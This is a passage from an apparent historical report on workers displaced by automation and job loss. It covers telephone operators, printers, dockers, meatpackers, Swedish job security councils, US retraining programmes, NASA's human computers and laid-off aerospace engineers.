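| Linotype | 4 | Nearly all of it | Losses until about 1896, then growth |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Some | Few losses |
| Stone-planer | 8 | Some, but planers employed few stonecutters | About half gone by 1915 |
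| Owens bottle machine | 18 | None | More than half gone by 1917 |

### Why AT&T took so long to automate

Before dial telephones, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she plugged a cord into a switchboard to join the two lines. By 1920 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was the country's largest employer, and operators were about half of its workforce. Nearly all were white, American-born women, and most were under 26. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. In a working paper, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2020) put operators at 1.9 percent of employed women in 1920, about the same share as general office clerks had of all American jobs in 2017.

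Mechanical switching connected local calls without an operator. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. Inventors had a working system in the early 1890s, but AT&T installed its first only around 1919 and did not finish converting its network until 1978. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) summarise a second study in which they used company records to find out why the change took so long.

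AT&T began testing automatic switching equipment in 1902 and found that it cost more and performed worse than operators. That changed as the network grew, because the number of possible connections rose much faster than the number of subscribers. 1,000 subscribers can form about 500,000 pairs of callers, and 10,000 can form nearly 50 million. One exchange served up to about 10,000 subscribers, so a call in a large city often had to pass through several operators at different exchanges. The number of operators needed rose steeply and service got worse. Operators still coped well in small towns with a single exchange, so in 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended machines for large cities and operators for small ones.

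Even then, the company's regional subsidiaries decided when to convert each exchange. They needed two or three years to get regulators' approval, install equipment, distribute dial telephones and print new directories. The Depression reduced investment, and wartime limits on copper stopped it almost completely. Of the factors the economists measured, population was by far the strongest predictor of whether a city converted by 1940. Cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were somewhat more likely to convert, but company unions replaced the independent ones soon afterwards. Knowing that the machine existed was therefore little help in predicting when an operator in a particular town would lose her job. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

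### What the switch did to later job-seekers

Such accidents of timing let Feigenbaum and Gross separate the effect of dial telephones from other changes in young women's work. They dated the changeovers using a company document and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually changed over within minutes. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched to dial. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared changes in those cities with changes in cities of similar size that still had operators.

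After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. This affected more women than there were jobs lost, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. The companies were therefore always hiring, and 13.7 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

Yet the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. The published estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, from a base of about 40 percent, and the economists found no clear change in marriage or school attendance either. But the employment estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of all young women in these cities, so the estimate doesn't quite rule out that every lost job left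 one more young woman without work.

The jobs young women took instead make that unlikely. Among employed young women, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.52 points and the share working as waitresses rose by 0.81. Typists earned about as much as operators, and waitresses earned less. On average, young women worked in occupations that paid about 1 percent less, or 2 percent less for those aged 16 to 20.

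Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring them. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They reached this explanation partly by ruling out others, such as falling wages, for which they had limited data. Other jobs made up for the lost ones less fully in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

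### What happened to the operators themselves

Women who were already operators are harder to study, because most changed their surname when they married and historians usually match census records by name. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. Descendants who know a woman's maiden and married names can link her records under both. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and gave more weight to the kinds of women genealogists were less likely to have traced.

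They also matched about three-quarters of the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, almost five for each operator on average. They then compared the gap between operators and neighbours in cities that switched to dial with the same gap in cities that did not. This removes the effect of a local boom or slump, which would have affected the neighbours too.

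Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later. For those over 25, the difference was 12 to 14 points. Few of them found another job in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard in a hotel or office.

Operators over 25 were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. The effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and they held occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those they would have held without the switch. Because the census did not ask about income until 1940, these figures use the typical pay of each occupation and miss pay cuts within the same occupation. Older operators were also more likely to move away.

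For a survey published in 1933, Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, a federal agency, interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 worked for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. The other 27 had neither kind of job. Many of the operators had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for them, which is the only organised help that Feigenbaum and Gross mention.

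### Why some trades fared better

Growing demand helped printers most, but it had to grow a great deal. Barnett pointed out that an elasticity of demand of 1 isn't enough in practice to keep everyone employed, because wages are only part of the price. Suppose typesetters' wages make up half the cost of a printed page, and a free machine lets each typesetter do four times as much. The page becomes 37.5 percent cheaper, but customers must buy four times as many pages to keep all the typesetters at work, which takes an elasticity of almost 3.

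Bottles could not meet that condition, because the bottle is a small part of the price of a beer and cheaper bottles did little to increase beer sales. Bottle production did rise by about half between 1905 and 1924, largely because customers had come to prefer food and drink in glass, but one attendant on an Owens machine could do the work of eighteen blowers. Telephone use also grew, and the number of telephone-company operators nationally rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 before falling to 153,000 in 1940. By then the remaining work was mostly long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which needed experienced women. The share of operators who were women aged 16 to 25 fell from more than two-thirds in 1920 to less than a third in 1940.

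Overlapping skills probably mattered more than union strength. The blowers' association controlled about nine-tenths of its trade and still could not place its members on a machine that did not require their skills. A compositor already knew almost everything a Linotype operator needed to know except the keyboard. That advantage ended when computers replaced the Linotype in the 1970s, and the printers bargained for job guarantees.

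Controlling entry to a trade matters most when a machine spreads slowly. Barnett noticed that gradual change lets a trade shrink through retirement only if displaced workers can fill the remaining vacancies. A blower of beer bottles often couldn't make prescription bottles, or wouldn't leave his house and family for a factory in another town. Employers therefore trained apprentices for those jobs, and the machine later displaced the apprentices too.

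Telephone companies had an easier starting point because operators quit so often. If 40 percent leave each year and are not replaced, only 36 percent remain after two years, about the time it took to prepare a conversion to dial service. But a switchboard needed its full staff until dial service began, so a company could use attrition only by filling vacancies with temporary workers. The women who quit were also mainly those who would have lost least from a layoff.

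Older workers did worst in both trades. Compositors who were too slow for the keyboard had spent decades on a single skill, and operators over 25 had stayed in one of the few jobs that offered women a career. The older operators' losses are easy to miss in the averages because so many women of the time left work anyway. Among all the women Feigenbaum and Gross followed, both operators and their neighbours, only 41 percent still had a job ten years later.

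## 1945–1980: job guarantees, retraining laws and Sweden's job security councils

By the 1950s American factories had machines that loaded, checked and passed on their own work, which people called automation. It worried policymakers, and Congress's Joint Economic Committee held hearings on it in 1955 and 1960, according to the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Unemployment gave them some reason to worry. Arnold Weber noted in *How to Retrain the Unemployed*, an essay from the early 1960s, that the rate had dropped below 5 percent in only one month of the previous five years. Nearly two years into a recovery, more than 900,000 Americans had been out of work for 15 weeks or longer.

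Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some blamed a mismatch between the skills of the unemployed and the new jobs, which called for retraining. Others blamed weak spending, which called for tax cuts and cheaper credit. Unions that could still obstruct new machines could also agree to accept them in return for concessions.

### The dockers sell their work rules

On the Pacific coast, gangs of dockers (longshoremen, in American usage) still moved most general cargo piece by piece. Their union, the ILWU, had won rules on gang size and on how much cargo a sling could lift at once. Other rules made dockers handle the same goods more than once. Shipping companies wanted these rules gone, and by 1957 the union's leaders had privately decided they might give them up for money.

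According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leader, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues thought they could not fight machines port by port indefinitely. The union had few allies, and its members wanted pensions and health benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the employers signed with the union on 18 October, revised the rules on sling loads, repeated handling and gang sizes. Under the terms reproduced in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, employers could bring in labour-saving devices and stop using unnecessary men, and in return they would pay for benefits that protected workers from the effects of the machines.

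The employers put about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. Dockers at the time got higher wages, job security and better pensions. The industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, according to FoundSF. The fund therefore cost the employers roughly a seventh of what they saved, though they also paid the higher wages.

*Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* describes the ranking that decided which dockworkers benefited from the agreement. "A" men were fully registered union members who had first call on work and could claim all the benefits. "B" men were only partly registered and worked when the list of A men ran out. They received the ordinary holiday and welfare benefits but nothing from the new agreement. The B men had the least protection, and they would have been the first to lose work if it had become scarce.

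The agreement changed how dockers handled loose cargo, but within a few years shipping containers were removing much of that cargo from the docks altogether. By 1971 the union was demanding a full week's work or pay for its members, control of container work and no further cuts in gang size. Talks stalled, and the dockers went on strike that July.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, wrote in a 1979 book quoted by Air Freight News that dockers had accepted the new technology partly because it made the work easier, and that they had suffered only a temporary setback. However, Fairley had helped to negotiate the agreement, and he was writing about the men who stayed. The role survived, but with far fewer people for each ton of cargo. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as a precedent when it wrote about an automation dispute at a Los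 Angeles terminal.

### New York's printers sell their veto

Printers' skills had won them the job of operating Linotype machines, but computer typesetting did not require those skills, since anyone who could type could enter the text. The New York local of their union, known as Big Six, therefore tried to keep the computers out.

The printers' union could hold off automation for a while because a newspaper that misses a day's sales never gets them back. The New York Times first planned to switch to computers in 1964. But after a 114-day strike in 1962–63, the city's publishers gave up their right to new forms of automation in a 1965 settlement, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. The title refers to an older rule under which newspapers paid printers to reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print.

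In another dispute, the local's leader, Bertram Powers, demanded half of the wages that the New York Post would save with a typesetting computer. The Post's owner replied that her paper could not afford to pay that, and she got rid of the machine. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the journalists' union was almost as alarmed as the publishers, because its members would also lose their jobs if more papers closed. By 1967 only three of Manhattan's seven big dailies were left. Television and the growth of the suburbs had also hurt the papers, so the printers were only partly to blame.

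In 1974 the union gave up its veto over automation in exchange for lifetime jobs for the printers on staff. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reports that members voted 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that let the Times and the Daily News automate completely. According to the postal workers' union, APWU (2003), the Washington Post, which had about 1,000 printers, signed a similar guarantee the same year.

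An employer that guarantees jobs for life has to wait for much of the saving from new technology. If a newspaper makes this promise to 1,000 printers and 5 percent of those remaining leave each year, it still employs about 569 at the end of an eleven-year contract, however little typesetting is left. That is expensive, but publishers knew the cost would shrink every year, and a strike could have cost them more. The guarantee protected printers only as long as the newspaper stayed in business.

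The role ended quickly. The Times printed its last edition from Linotype metal in July 1978, and in 1986 the International Typographical Union's members voted to merge with the communications workers. The contract had made no provision for young people who might have become printers, though by then training them for the trade would not have helped them. In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a chapter on New York's workers in these decades, Freeman (2021) concludes that unions had some success protecting their members' jobs but less preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations.

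### Armour's offer to 431 meatpackers

A union has little to bargain with when the employer is closing the whole plant. In 1959 the meatpacking company Armour, which was closing several old plants, agreed with two unions to set up an Automation Committee to look for ways to help the workers who lost their jobs.

After Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant, the committee offered retraining to 431 of the displaced workers. Only 170 applied, and the state employment service judged that 60 of them showed real promise of benefiting. It advised the other 110, some of whom had worked for Armour for up to 20 years, to look for work as labourers.

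The result became well known, and many people took it as proof that the unemployed did not want to retrain. Weber, who ran a later Armour programme in Fort Worth, Texas, thought much of this concern was unjustified. The committee paid the first $60 of a course and half of the rest, up to $150 in total. A worker who chose a $240 course had to pay $90, plus the full amount of anything above $240. Weber also doubted the screening, since the courses included typing, welding, upholstery, meat-cutting and cake-decorating, none of which seemed to need strict entry standards.

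Retraining probably faced obstacles besides cost. In 1960 General Electric began offering employees facing permanent layoff a choice between retraining on almost full pay and a generous lump sum. By August 1961 nearly all of the roughly 1,700 people covered by the plan had taken the lump sum. Weber argued that workers enrol when they can see a definite job at the end of the course. On that view, a meatpacker who turned down a typing course may have known more about the local job market than the people who designed the offer.

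A programme in Bridgeport, Connecticut, shows how selection can make retraining look better than it is. Of 2,143 possible candidates, many were not interested and more than 750 failed the tests or interviews. The programme admitted 143 people to a five-week course in machine-shop skills. At the last count, 57 had finished, and 53 of those had jobs with local firms. Government observers called it a success, but people who had passed such strict selection might have found work without the course.

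### The Manpower Development and Training Act

In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that mass unemployment in a time of prosperity "would be intolerable". Four days later he sent it a bill to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation and other technological change, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a history published by the Department of Labor. He signed the Manpower Development and Training Act on 15 March 1962. The act also made the government responsible for spreading information to help prevent or soften automation's harmful effects on workers (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 87-415*, 1962).

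Under the Act, officials tested and counselled unemployed people and referred them to an approved course or to training with an employer. The government paid for the course and gave trainees an allowance, linked to state unemployment benefit, for up to 52 weeks. This removed the fees that had put off Armour's workers, although Weber noted that the allowance was often too low to prevent hardship. After the training, officials tried to find the trainees jobs.

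The government had hoped to train 570,000 people by July 1965. Walsh, in *Industry Aids Manpower Programs*, counted 534,226 people in almost 9,930 projects by that September, at a cost of $607 million, or about $1,140 per person. Training took place in classrooms in roughly two-thirds of the projects and on the job in most of the others.

The trainees were not always the people who most needed help. About three-quarters of the long-term unemployed had not finished high school and 40 percent were over 45, but the first 4,500 trainees were mainly younger and better educated. Administrators had good reason to choose people whom employers would hire, and the Act directed them to aim for real vacancies, but this left out many of the older workers whose jobs had disappeared.

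A follow-up by the New York State Department of Labor found that 69 percent of graduates earned at least 50 cents an hour more than before their training. That was a large raise when the median male graduate earned $2.67 an hour. But wages rose generally in the 1960s, and without a similar group who had not trained, nobody could tell how much of the raise came from the course. Researchers later ran randomised trials of American training to answer that question.

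As unemployment fell, the training system shifted its focus from displaced factory workers to poor people and the young. From 1963 to 1971 the Department of Labor committed more than $6 billion to all its training programmes, which enrolled about 6 million people, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. In the early 1970s the Act also funded a programme for laid-off aerospace engineers.

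Historians have usually treated job training as a minor part of the War on Poverty, the social programmes of the 1960s. An essay at LaborOnline (2026), a labour history site, argues that it deserves more attention because the belief that unemployed people only need new skills shaped American debates for decades, starting with the debate over automation. The Act's record gave little support to that belief, because its administrators rejected many of the people it was supposed to help.

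### The 1966 commission

Some people still feared that automation would displace workers faster than any scheme could retrain them. In 1964 a Senate committee collected views on automation and a possible national commission. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (U.S. Senate, 1964) includes letters from the president of the machinists' union, the chairman of United Aircraft and the automation consultant John Diebold. Congress created the commission that year, and it reported in February 1966.

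The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that the number of people out of work depends on total spending in the economy, while technology largely determines which jobs disappear. Events seemed to support this conclusion. By the time the commission reported, unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent after a large tax cut and the start of heavy spending on the Vietnam War, even though factories kept automating.

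The commission thought economic growth alone would not help everyone, so it proposed public jobs for people who could not find other work, a minimum income for families, help with moving and a national computer system for matching workers to vacancies. Congress did not enact the minimum income, or the job programme on the scale proposed. The response therefore still relied on growth, which was its weakest part because a booming economy does not by itself get a 55-year-old meatpacker hired for an office job.

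### Rehn and Meidner: protecting workers instead of jobs

Swedish unions proposed letting weak firms close. Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at the blue-collar union confederation LO, set out the plan in a report to its 1951 congress. They wanted full employment without inflation, and equal pay for the same work whether or not the employer was profitable.

Suppose one sawmill can afford 12 kronor an hour and another can afford 18. If each union branch bargains alone, the first mill survives on low wages and the second pays more. If a national agreement sets 15 kronor for both, the first mill has to modernise or close, and the second has 3 kronor an hour left over to spend on expanding, so the common wage moves work towards productive firms. Rehn and Meidner added tight budgets to stop the strong firms from bidding up wages and prices.

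The remaining part of the plan was an active labour market policy, without which the rest would have been harsh on displaced workers. The state would find them vacancies, retrain them and pay their moving costs, giving them security without protecting particular jobs. Swedish governments built up these services from the late 1950s. Many of the closing workplaces were in the north and many of the vacancies in the south, and people joked that the initials of the Labour Market Board, AMS, stood for *alla måste söderut*, "everyone must go south". Moving was hard for people who owned a house or had a working spouse or elderly parents nearby. The plan also relied on strong firms to keep hiring, which became less certain when growth slowed in the 1970s.

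*Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023), a report by the Swedish research institute SNS, found that workers in present-day Sweden lose less income after a layoff than workers in many other rich countries, and that the typical layoff has no long-run effect on earnings. Mass layoffs, however, reduce earnings by 20 percent in the following year, and part of the loss lasts for many years. Older, less-educated factory workers in rural areas tend to lose most. These figures are not a test of Rehn and Meidner's model, because Swedish wages are also unusually equal, which limits how much pay workers lose when they change employers.

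### How a job security council works

White-collar workers found that the public employment service did little for them, so in the 1970s their unions and employers agreed to set up job security councils, private organisations that the two sides run together. Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022) dates the system to 1974. Andersson's *Early counselling of displaced workers* (2018) reports that such agreements covered about 60 percent of the Swedish labour force by 2018. Private-sector blue-collar workers were covered only from 2004, through a fund called TSL.

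Employers pay a regular fee, typically about 0.3 percent of their wage bill. For somebody who earns 30,000 kronor a month, that is 90 kronor a month. Because all member firms pay continuously, a company in trouble does not have to pay for its layoffs alone. The agreement also covers workers who do not belong to the union.

In the TSL scheme, the employer and the union apply together for workers who are losing their jobs. If the firm is bankrupt, the union can apply alone. The two sides choose a coaching company from an approved list, and help can start during the notice period, while the worker is still being paid. More than 85 percent of the workers Andersson studied started getting help before their last day.

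The coach and the worker plan the job search together. They list what the worker can do, consider which jobs might use those skills, write applications and practise interviews. The scheme may also pay for some training. There is no fixed number of meetings. Coaches do not enforce the rules for unemployment benefits, so a worker can admit to doubts or a bad week without risking those benefits. The aim is a stable job, or some other solution, within twelve months.

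Government Executive (2017) describes a single mother who had moved from Germany to an industrial town in Sweden to work for Whirlpool. When the company announced layoffs in 2014, she worried about her immigration status and about supporting her daughter. Within minutes, colleagues and managers told her that TRR, the white-collar council, would help. This is a single case, but it shows one advantage of an established council: people know about it before they need it.

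### Does early help work?

By its own figures, TRR found new jobs for 88 percent of the laid-off workers it handled in 2016, according to TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, a trade union account that credits early intervention. This rate does not measure the council's effect, because many of these workers would have found jobs without its help. In Andersson's sample of laid-off blue-collar workers, some of whom received no help from TSL, 93 percent found a new job before her data ended.

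Andersson made the first causal study of the system. To qualify for TSL's help, a worker needed twelve consecutive months with member employers. People with slightly more than a year's service should be much like people with slightly less, so any later difference between them probably comes from the help. She compared 2,449 workers on either side of the line who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2006 and 2012. Crossing the line raised the chance of getting help by only 35 percentage points, so she scaled up the differences between the groups to estimate the effect of getting help.

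She found no significant effect on unemployment or income over the next two years, but the estimates are very imprecise. She estimated that the coaching raised the chance of becoming unemployed by 7 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 37, so the coaching could have helped or harmed people substantially.

The new jobs did seem to last longer. Workers who received help were about 42 percentage points more likely to find a next job that lasted at least 18 months. This may mean coaches helped people hold out for a job that suited them. But Andersson's records overstate some workers' length of service, so she left out people who appeared to be just over the threshold. When she included them, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

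The study also covers the workers for whom a council probably matters least. Those near the one-year cutoff were 32 years old on average, compared with 39 in the full sample, and had few job-specific skills to lose. A coach might help a 55-year-old much more after 30 years in one mill, or might not help at all, and the study's method cannot show which.

### Paying people to study in mid-career

A council that starts helping workers when they are laid off can do little for someone who expects to lose their job in five years. In 2022 Sweden introduced a state grant for people who want to retrain while they still have a job. It was part of a bargain between unions and employers over dismissal law. In a Lund University law thesis, *Från anställningsskydd till sysselsättningstrygghet*, Jensen (2023) describes it as compensation to employees for weaker protection in several areas.

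The grant replaces up to 80 percent of a person's pay for at most 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years and 12 of the past 24 months, which in practice excludes anyone under 27. The course has to strengthen their position in the labour market. The grant is capped at 5,995 kronor a week for 2027, according to *24 000 kronor för att byta yrke* (Habbe, 2026). Somebody who earns 30,000 kronor a month gets the full 80 percent, but at 40,000 the grant replaces about 65 percent. Students can add a state loan, and the job security councils top up the grant for some employees.

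The scheme started poorly. By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied, and CSN, the student-aid agency, had approved only 23 percent of the cases it had decided. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, blames the long delays on hurried preparation, missing computer systems, complicated rules and many applications from people who did not qualify. Unions and employers also disagreed with CSN about what it means to strengthen one's position. CSN required an improvement on the applicant's current position, while they wanted to leave more of the choice to the individual.

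In 2025 the number of recipients rose by 68 percent to 20,900, and CSN paid out 2.3 billion kronor, according to its *Studiestödet 2025* (2026). By October 2026 CSN had approved 63 percent of that year's applicants, compared with 15 percent in October 2022, but it expected to spend only 3.5 billion of the 7.3 billion kronor set aside for 2026.

*Fler får studiestöd för att skola om sig* (2026), an article in the white-collar union magazine Kollega, attributes the unspent money to rejected applications. In 2025 the most common reason for rejection was that the course was too long. But even if CSN had approved everyone at the same average cost, it would have spent only about 5.6 billion, because too few people apply. The head of the council for local government workers told a newspaper that many have never heard of the grant. Her council surveyed 1,635 employees in public services such as care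 and schools. Nearly six in ten had thought about or taken steps towards a new occupation or further study in the past year, but about eight in ten did not know they could study on 80 percent of their pay.

Few grant recipients start with a low level of education. In 2025, 86 percent studied beyond upper secondary level, and only 0.2 percent took compulsory-school courses. Seven in ten were 40 or older, which is unusual for retraining. SNS's *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024) sets out the case for directing public money first to people who could not otherwise afford to study, and to courses they would not have taken anyway.

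Hjortsberg thinks it is too early to judge the long-term effects. He thinks a fair evaluation can begin only with people who received a decision before their course started, and he expected this to become normal from 2025.

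## 1945–1975: human computers and aerospace engineers

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American agency that became NASA in 1958, employed hundreds of people, nearly all of them women, as "computers" to do its arithmetic. Electronic machines took over that work in the 1950s and 1960s, and many of the women learned to program them. From 1968, thousands of aerospace engineers also lost their jobs, though because of a cut in government spending rather than automation. Their case is still a useful test of whether specialists can change field when demand for their speciality falls everywhere at once.

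### From calculating to programming

The agency's Langley laboratory in Virginia hired its first group of women computers in 1935. They read measurements from wind-tunnel instruments, worked through formulas on mechanical calculators and plotted the results. For a long calculation, an engineer or senior computer split the formula into simple steps and gave each step a column on a large sheet, which the computers filled in. In 1943, when the war had made staff scarce, Langley began hiring Black women for a segregated unit, West Area Computing. Dorothy Vaughan, a former mathematics teacher, ran it from 1949. Margot Lee Shetterly's book *Hidden Figures* (2016) made the unit famous.

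Langley had an automatic calculating machine by the late 1940s and bought faster IBM computers in the 1950s. The switch to machines took years, partly because people did not fully trust them. As late as 1962, the astronaut John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson, who had started in West Area Computing, to check by hand an IBM computer's figures for his flight around the Earth.

People also had to program the machines. A programmer turned an equation into a series of steps, much as a senior computer had laid out the columns of a calculation sheet, and needed to notice when an answer looked wrong. A woman who had set up calculations therefore already knew much of the new job, just as compositors had when they moved to the Linotype. Vaughan taught herself FORTRAN, the programming language IBM released in 1957, and taught it to colleagues. Annie Easley, who joined the agency's Cleveland laboratory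 as a computer in 1955, later wrote programs for the Centaur rocket.

Some of the women kept their jobs but lost rank, or had to pay for their own advancement. NASA closed West Area Computing in 1958 and moved Vaughan to a new computing division. She tried to become a manager again but never did, and retired in 1971. Easley finished a mathematics degree in 1977 while working, and paid for it herself. Mary Jackson, another former West Area computer, became an engineer in 1958 after taking evening classes at a white school, which she needed the city's permission to attend.

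Women who had mainly filled in columns or read instruments probably found programming harder to enter, and evening classes were difficult for anyone with small children. It is unclear how many left for these reasons, because the best-known accounts follow women who had long careers. NASA's rapid growth in the early 1960s also helped the women who stayed, because it created a lot of new calculation work.

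### Why the engineers lost their jobs

That growth ended in the late 1960s. The Defense Department cut its spending, NASA reduced its space programme, and in 1971 Congress cancelled a planned supersonic airliner. Airlines, short of money in a recession, also ordered fewer aircraft. Time reported in 1970 that new defence contracts had fallen from a peak of $42.3 billion a year in 1968 to $34.4 billion, and that the Pentagon expected $28 billion the next year.

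These engineers lost their jobs because contracts were cancelled, and like the bottle-blowers they had years of experience that few other employers wanted. Unlike workers replaced by a machine, they had some hope that their old work would return. Geoffrey Potter, who worked for the engineers' professional society, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), recalled that an engineer whose contract at Lockheed ended on a Friday used to start at North American on the Monday. By 1970 he knew people with doctorates who had been out of work for a year and still felt sure that the next large contract would bring them back.

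Unemployment among American engineers rose from 0.7 percent in 1968 to 2.9 percent in 1971, and reached 5.3 percent among aerospace engineers late that year, according to *An Analysis of the Validity of Commercial Industry Employment Barriers* (Ware, 1973). Even the aerospace rate was slightly below the national average of about 6 percent. But these figures don't count engineers who had taken menial jobs as unemployed, and one association of technical professionals thought 10 percent was more realistic for scientists and engineers.

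Some of the unemployed had skills that they could hardly describe to a new employer. Ed Spoehel, a 44-year-old program designer, had earned about $20,000 a year at the defence company TRW, where he wrote a complex computer language for controlling spy satellites, among other things. His programming experience did not protect him, because it was narrow, the work was secret, and civilian firms had little use for the language. He had phoned at least 100 companies and got two meaningful interviews but no job.

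### The Technology Mobilization and Reemployment programme

In April 1971 President Nixon authorised a two-year programme for engineers, scientists and technicians who had lost aerospace or defence jobs. The Department of Labor estimated their number at 75,000 to 100,000 and set aside $42 million from the Manpower Development and Training Act budget. It aimed to place about 40,000 people in jobs and give financial help to 30,000. State employment offices ran special units in the areas with the most unemployed engineers.

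The typical participant was 35 to 54 years old, had 11 to 20 years of highly specialised experience and had earned $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Participants could get grants to travel to interviews elsewhere and to move house after finding a job. The programme also paid for courses and reimbursed employers for the time new staff spent learning. GAO's 1973 audit, *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians*, compared the plans with the results up to March of that year.

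| Type of help | People: goal | People: actual | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job search grants (up to $500) | 10,000 | 4,594 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
| Relocation grants (up to $1,200) | 10,000 | 1,819 | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| Retraining | 10,000 | 3,952 | $25 million | $5.6 million |
| Total | 30,000 | 10,365 | $40 million | $7.6 million |

The remaining $2 million paid for studies of where else engineers might work. The programme gave financial help to about a third of the people it had planned to help and spent less than a fifth of the money set aside for this. A lack of funds cannot explain the shortfall, though several local offices complained that they had too few staff.

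The Department reported a much better result for placements. It said the programme had helped 29,855 of 50,424 registered people find jobs, about three-quarters of its goal. The auditors thought this number was too high because offices had often claimed to have helped without evidence and had counted some people who never registered. The auditors could not work out the true figure.

### Too few vacancies in the wrong places

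Local offices looked for jobs mainly in their own areas, where aerospace firms had just laid off thousands of people. Between September 1971 and January 1972, the Los Angeles unit contacted about 180 employers, found an estimated 316 openings and sent 1,025 people to apply, but only 26 got jobs. Other groups were sending engineers to the same employers, and many of the firms only wanted a list of candidates for later. After advertising on the radio and by post, the office in nearby Van Nuys had 42 vacancies for about 1,100 people.

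In November 1970 the Department, the state of California and the National Society of Professional Engineers opened the National Registry for Engineers, a computerised register in Sacramento that matched engineers with vacancies across the country. Every unit was supposed to send it details of participants and unfilled jobs, but the auditors found applications for only 41 of the 118 participants they sampled. Units could also use weekly lists of vacancies from other cities. In New Orleans the auditors picked 50 engineering and technical vacancies that had been on these lists for five weeks on average, and found no sign that anyone had been referred to 43 of them.

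Better use of these tools would have filled some jobs sooner. But in May 1973 the register held 9,013 engineers and 973 vacancies, more than nine people for each job. It had made 49,453 referrals, and nobody had recorded how many led to work. Green (1972) objected that almost all the help went into finding jobs and very little into creating them. That study, *Aerospace Manpower Transfer to Small Business Enterprises*, was written for NASA and based on interviews with nearly 250 people in California.

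Green thought the federal effort was a modest success at best, and that each placement cost more than in even the most generous of the Department's other programmes. His firm was proposing its own programme to place engineers in small businesses, so it had some interest in finding the existing ones inadequate. But the auditors also concluded that such a programme does better when only one industry is in trouble, and they suggested temporary public jobs during a general slump.

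### Moving away and earning less

According to early figures, most professionals who found new jobs took a pay cut, which averaged about $2,500 a year. For someone who had earned $10,000 to $15,000, that was a loss of about 17 to 25 percent. Many had delayed their search because they hoped to get their old jobs back.

Officials were surprised by how many aerospace workers refused to move, since many had previously followed contracts from one region to another. A private employment agency told the auditors that about half of the roughly 1,000 unemployed engineers, scientists and technicians on its books would not relocate. The agency had about 800 related vacancies but placed only 10 to 20 percent of these workers.

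This seems to contradict the usual pattern. According to LeGrande's *Worker Relocation Assistance* (1983), professionals normally move more readily than other workers because they have invested heavily in their education and would rather change cities than careers. But in 1971 the aerospace industry was cutting jobs across the country, so an engineer who moved would often have had to change careers as well, giving up his home and still losing the value of his specialised skills.

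LeGrande also points out that owning a house in a declining area makes moving expensive. An engineer who had bought a house for $25,000 and could now sell it for only $22,500 would lose $2,500, more than twice the largest relocation grant, which was meant for moving household goods. Sweden paid people who relocated for work a grant equal to their loss on the sale of their home.

The smaller job search grants look like better value. Grants averaged about $200, and 42 of the 138 that the auditors sampled led to a job, so the programme paid roughly $650 in grants for each placement. But the Department acknowledged that most of these engineers had found the opening themselves or through a friend, and some would presumably have paid for the trip without a grant.

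### What kept engineers out of other industries

Some civilian employers advertised that they would not accept aerospace experience. They believed that engineers on government contracts were used to ordering the best parts regardless of cost. Placement officials also reported that employers expected these engineers to leave as soon as aerospace recovered.

Ware tested that last explanation. He sent questionnaires to 614 engineers and scientists who had lost aerospace jobs around Huntsville, Cape Kennedy and Atlanta, and to the 100 largest employers in each of three southern states. More than 60 percent of each group replied. He concluded that most engineers who found a proper job elsewhere would not go back to aerospace, and that most adapted well. He also did not find that most employers expected them to leave. The main obstacle was that the engineers were too specialised or had no experience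 outside aerospace.

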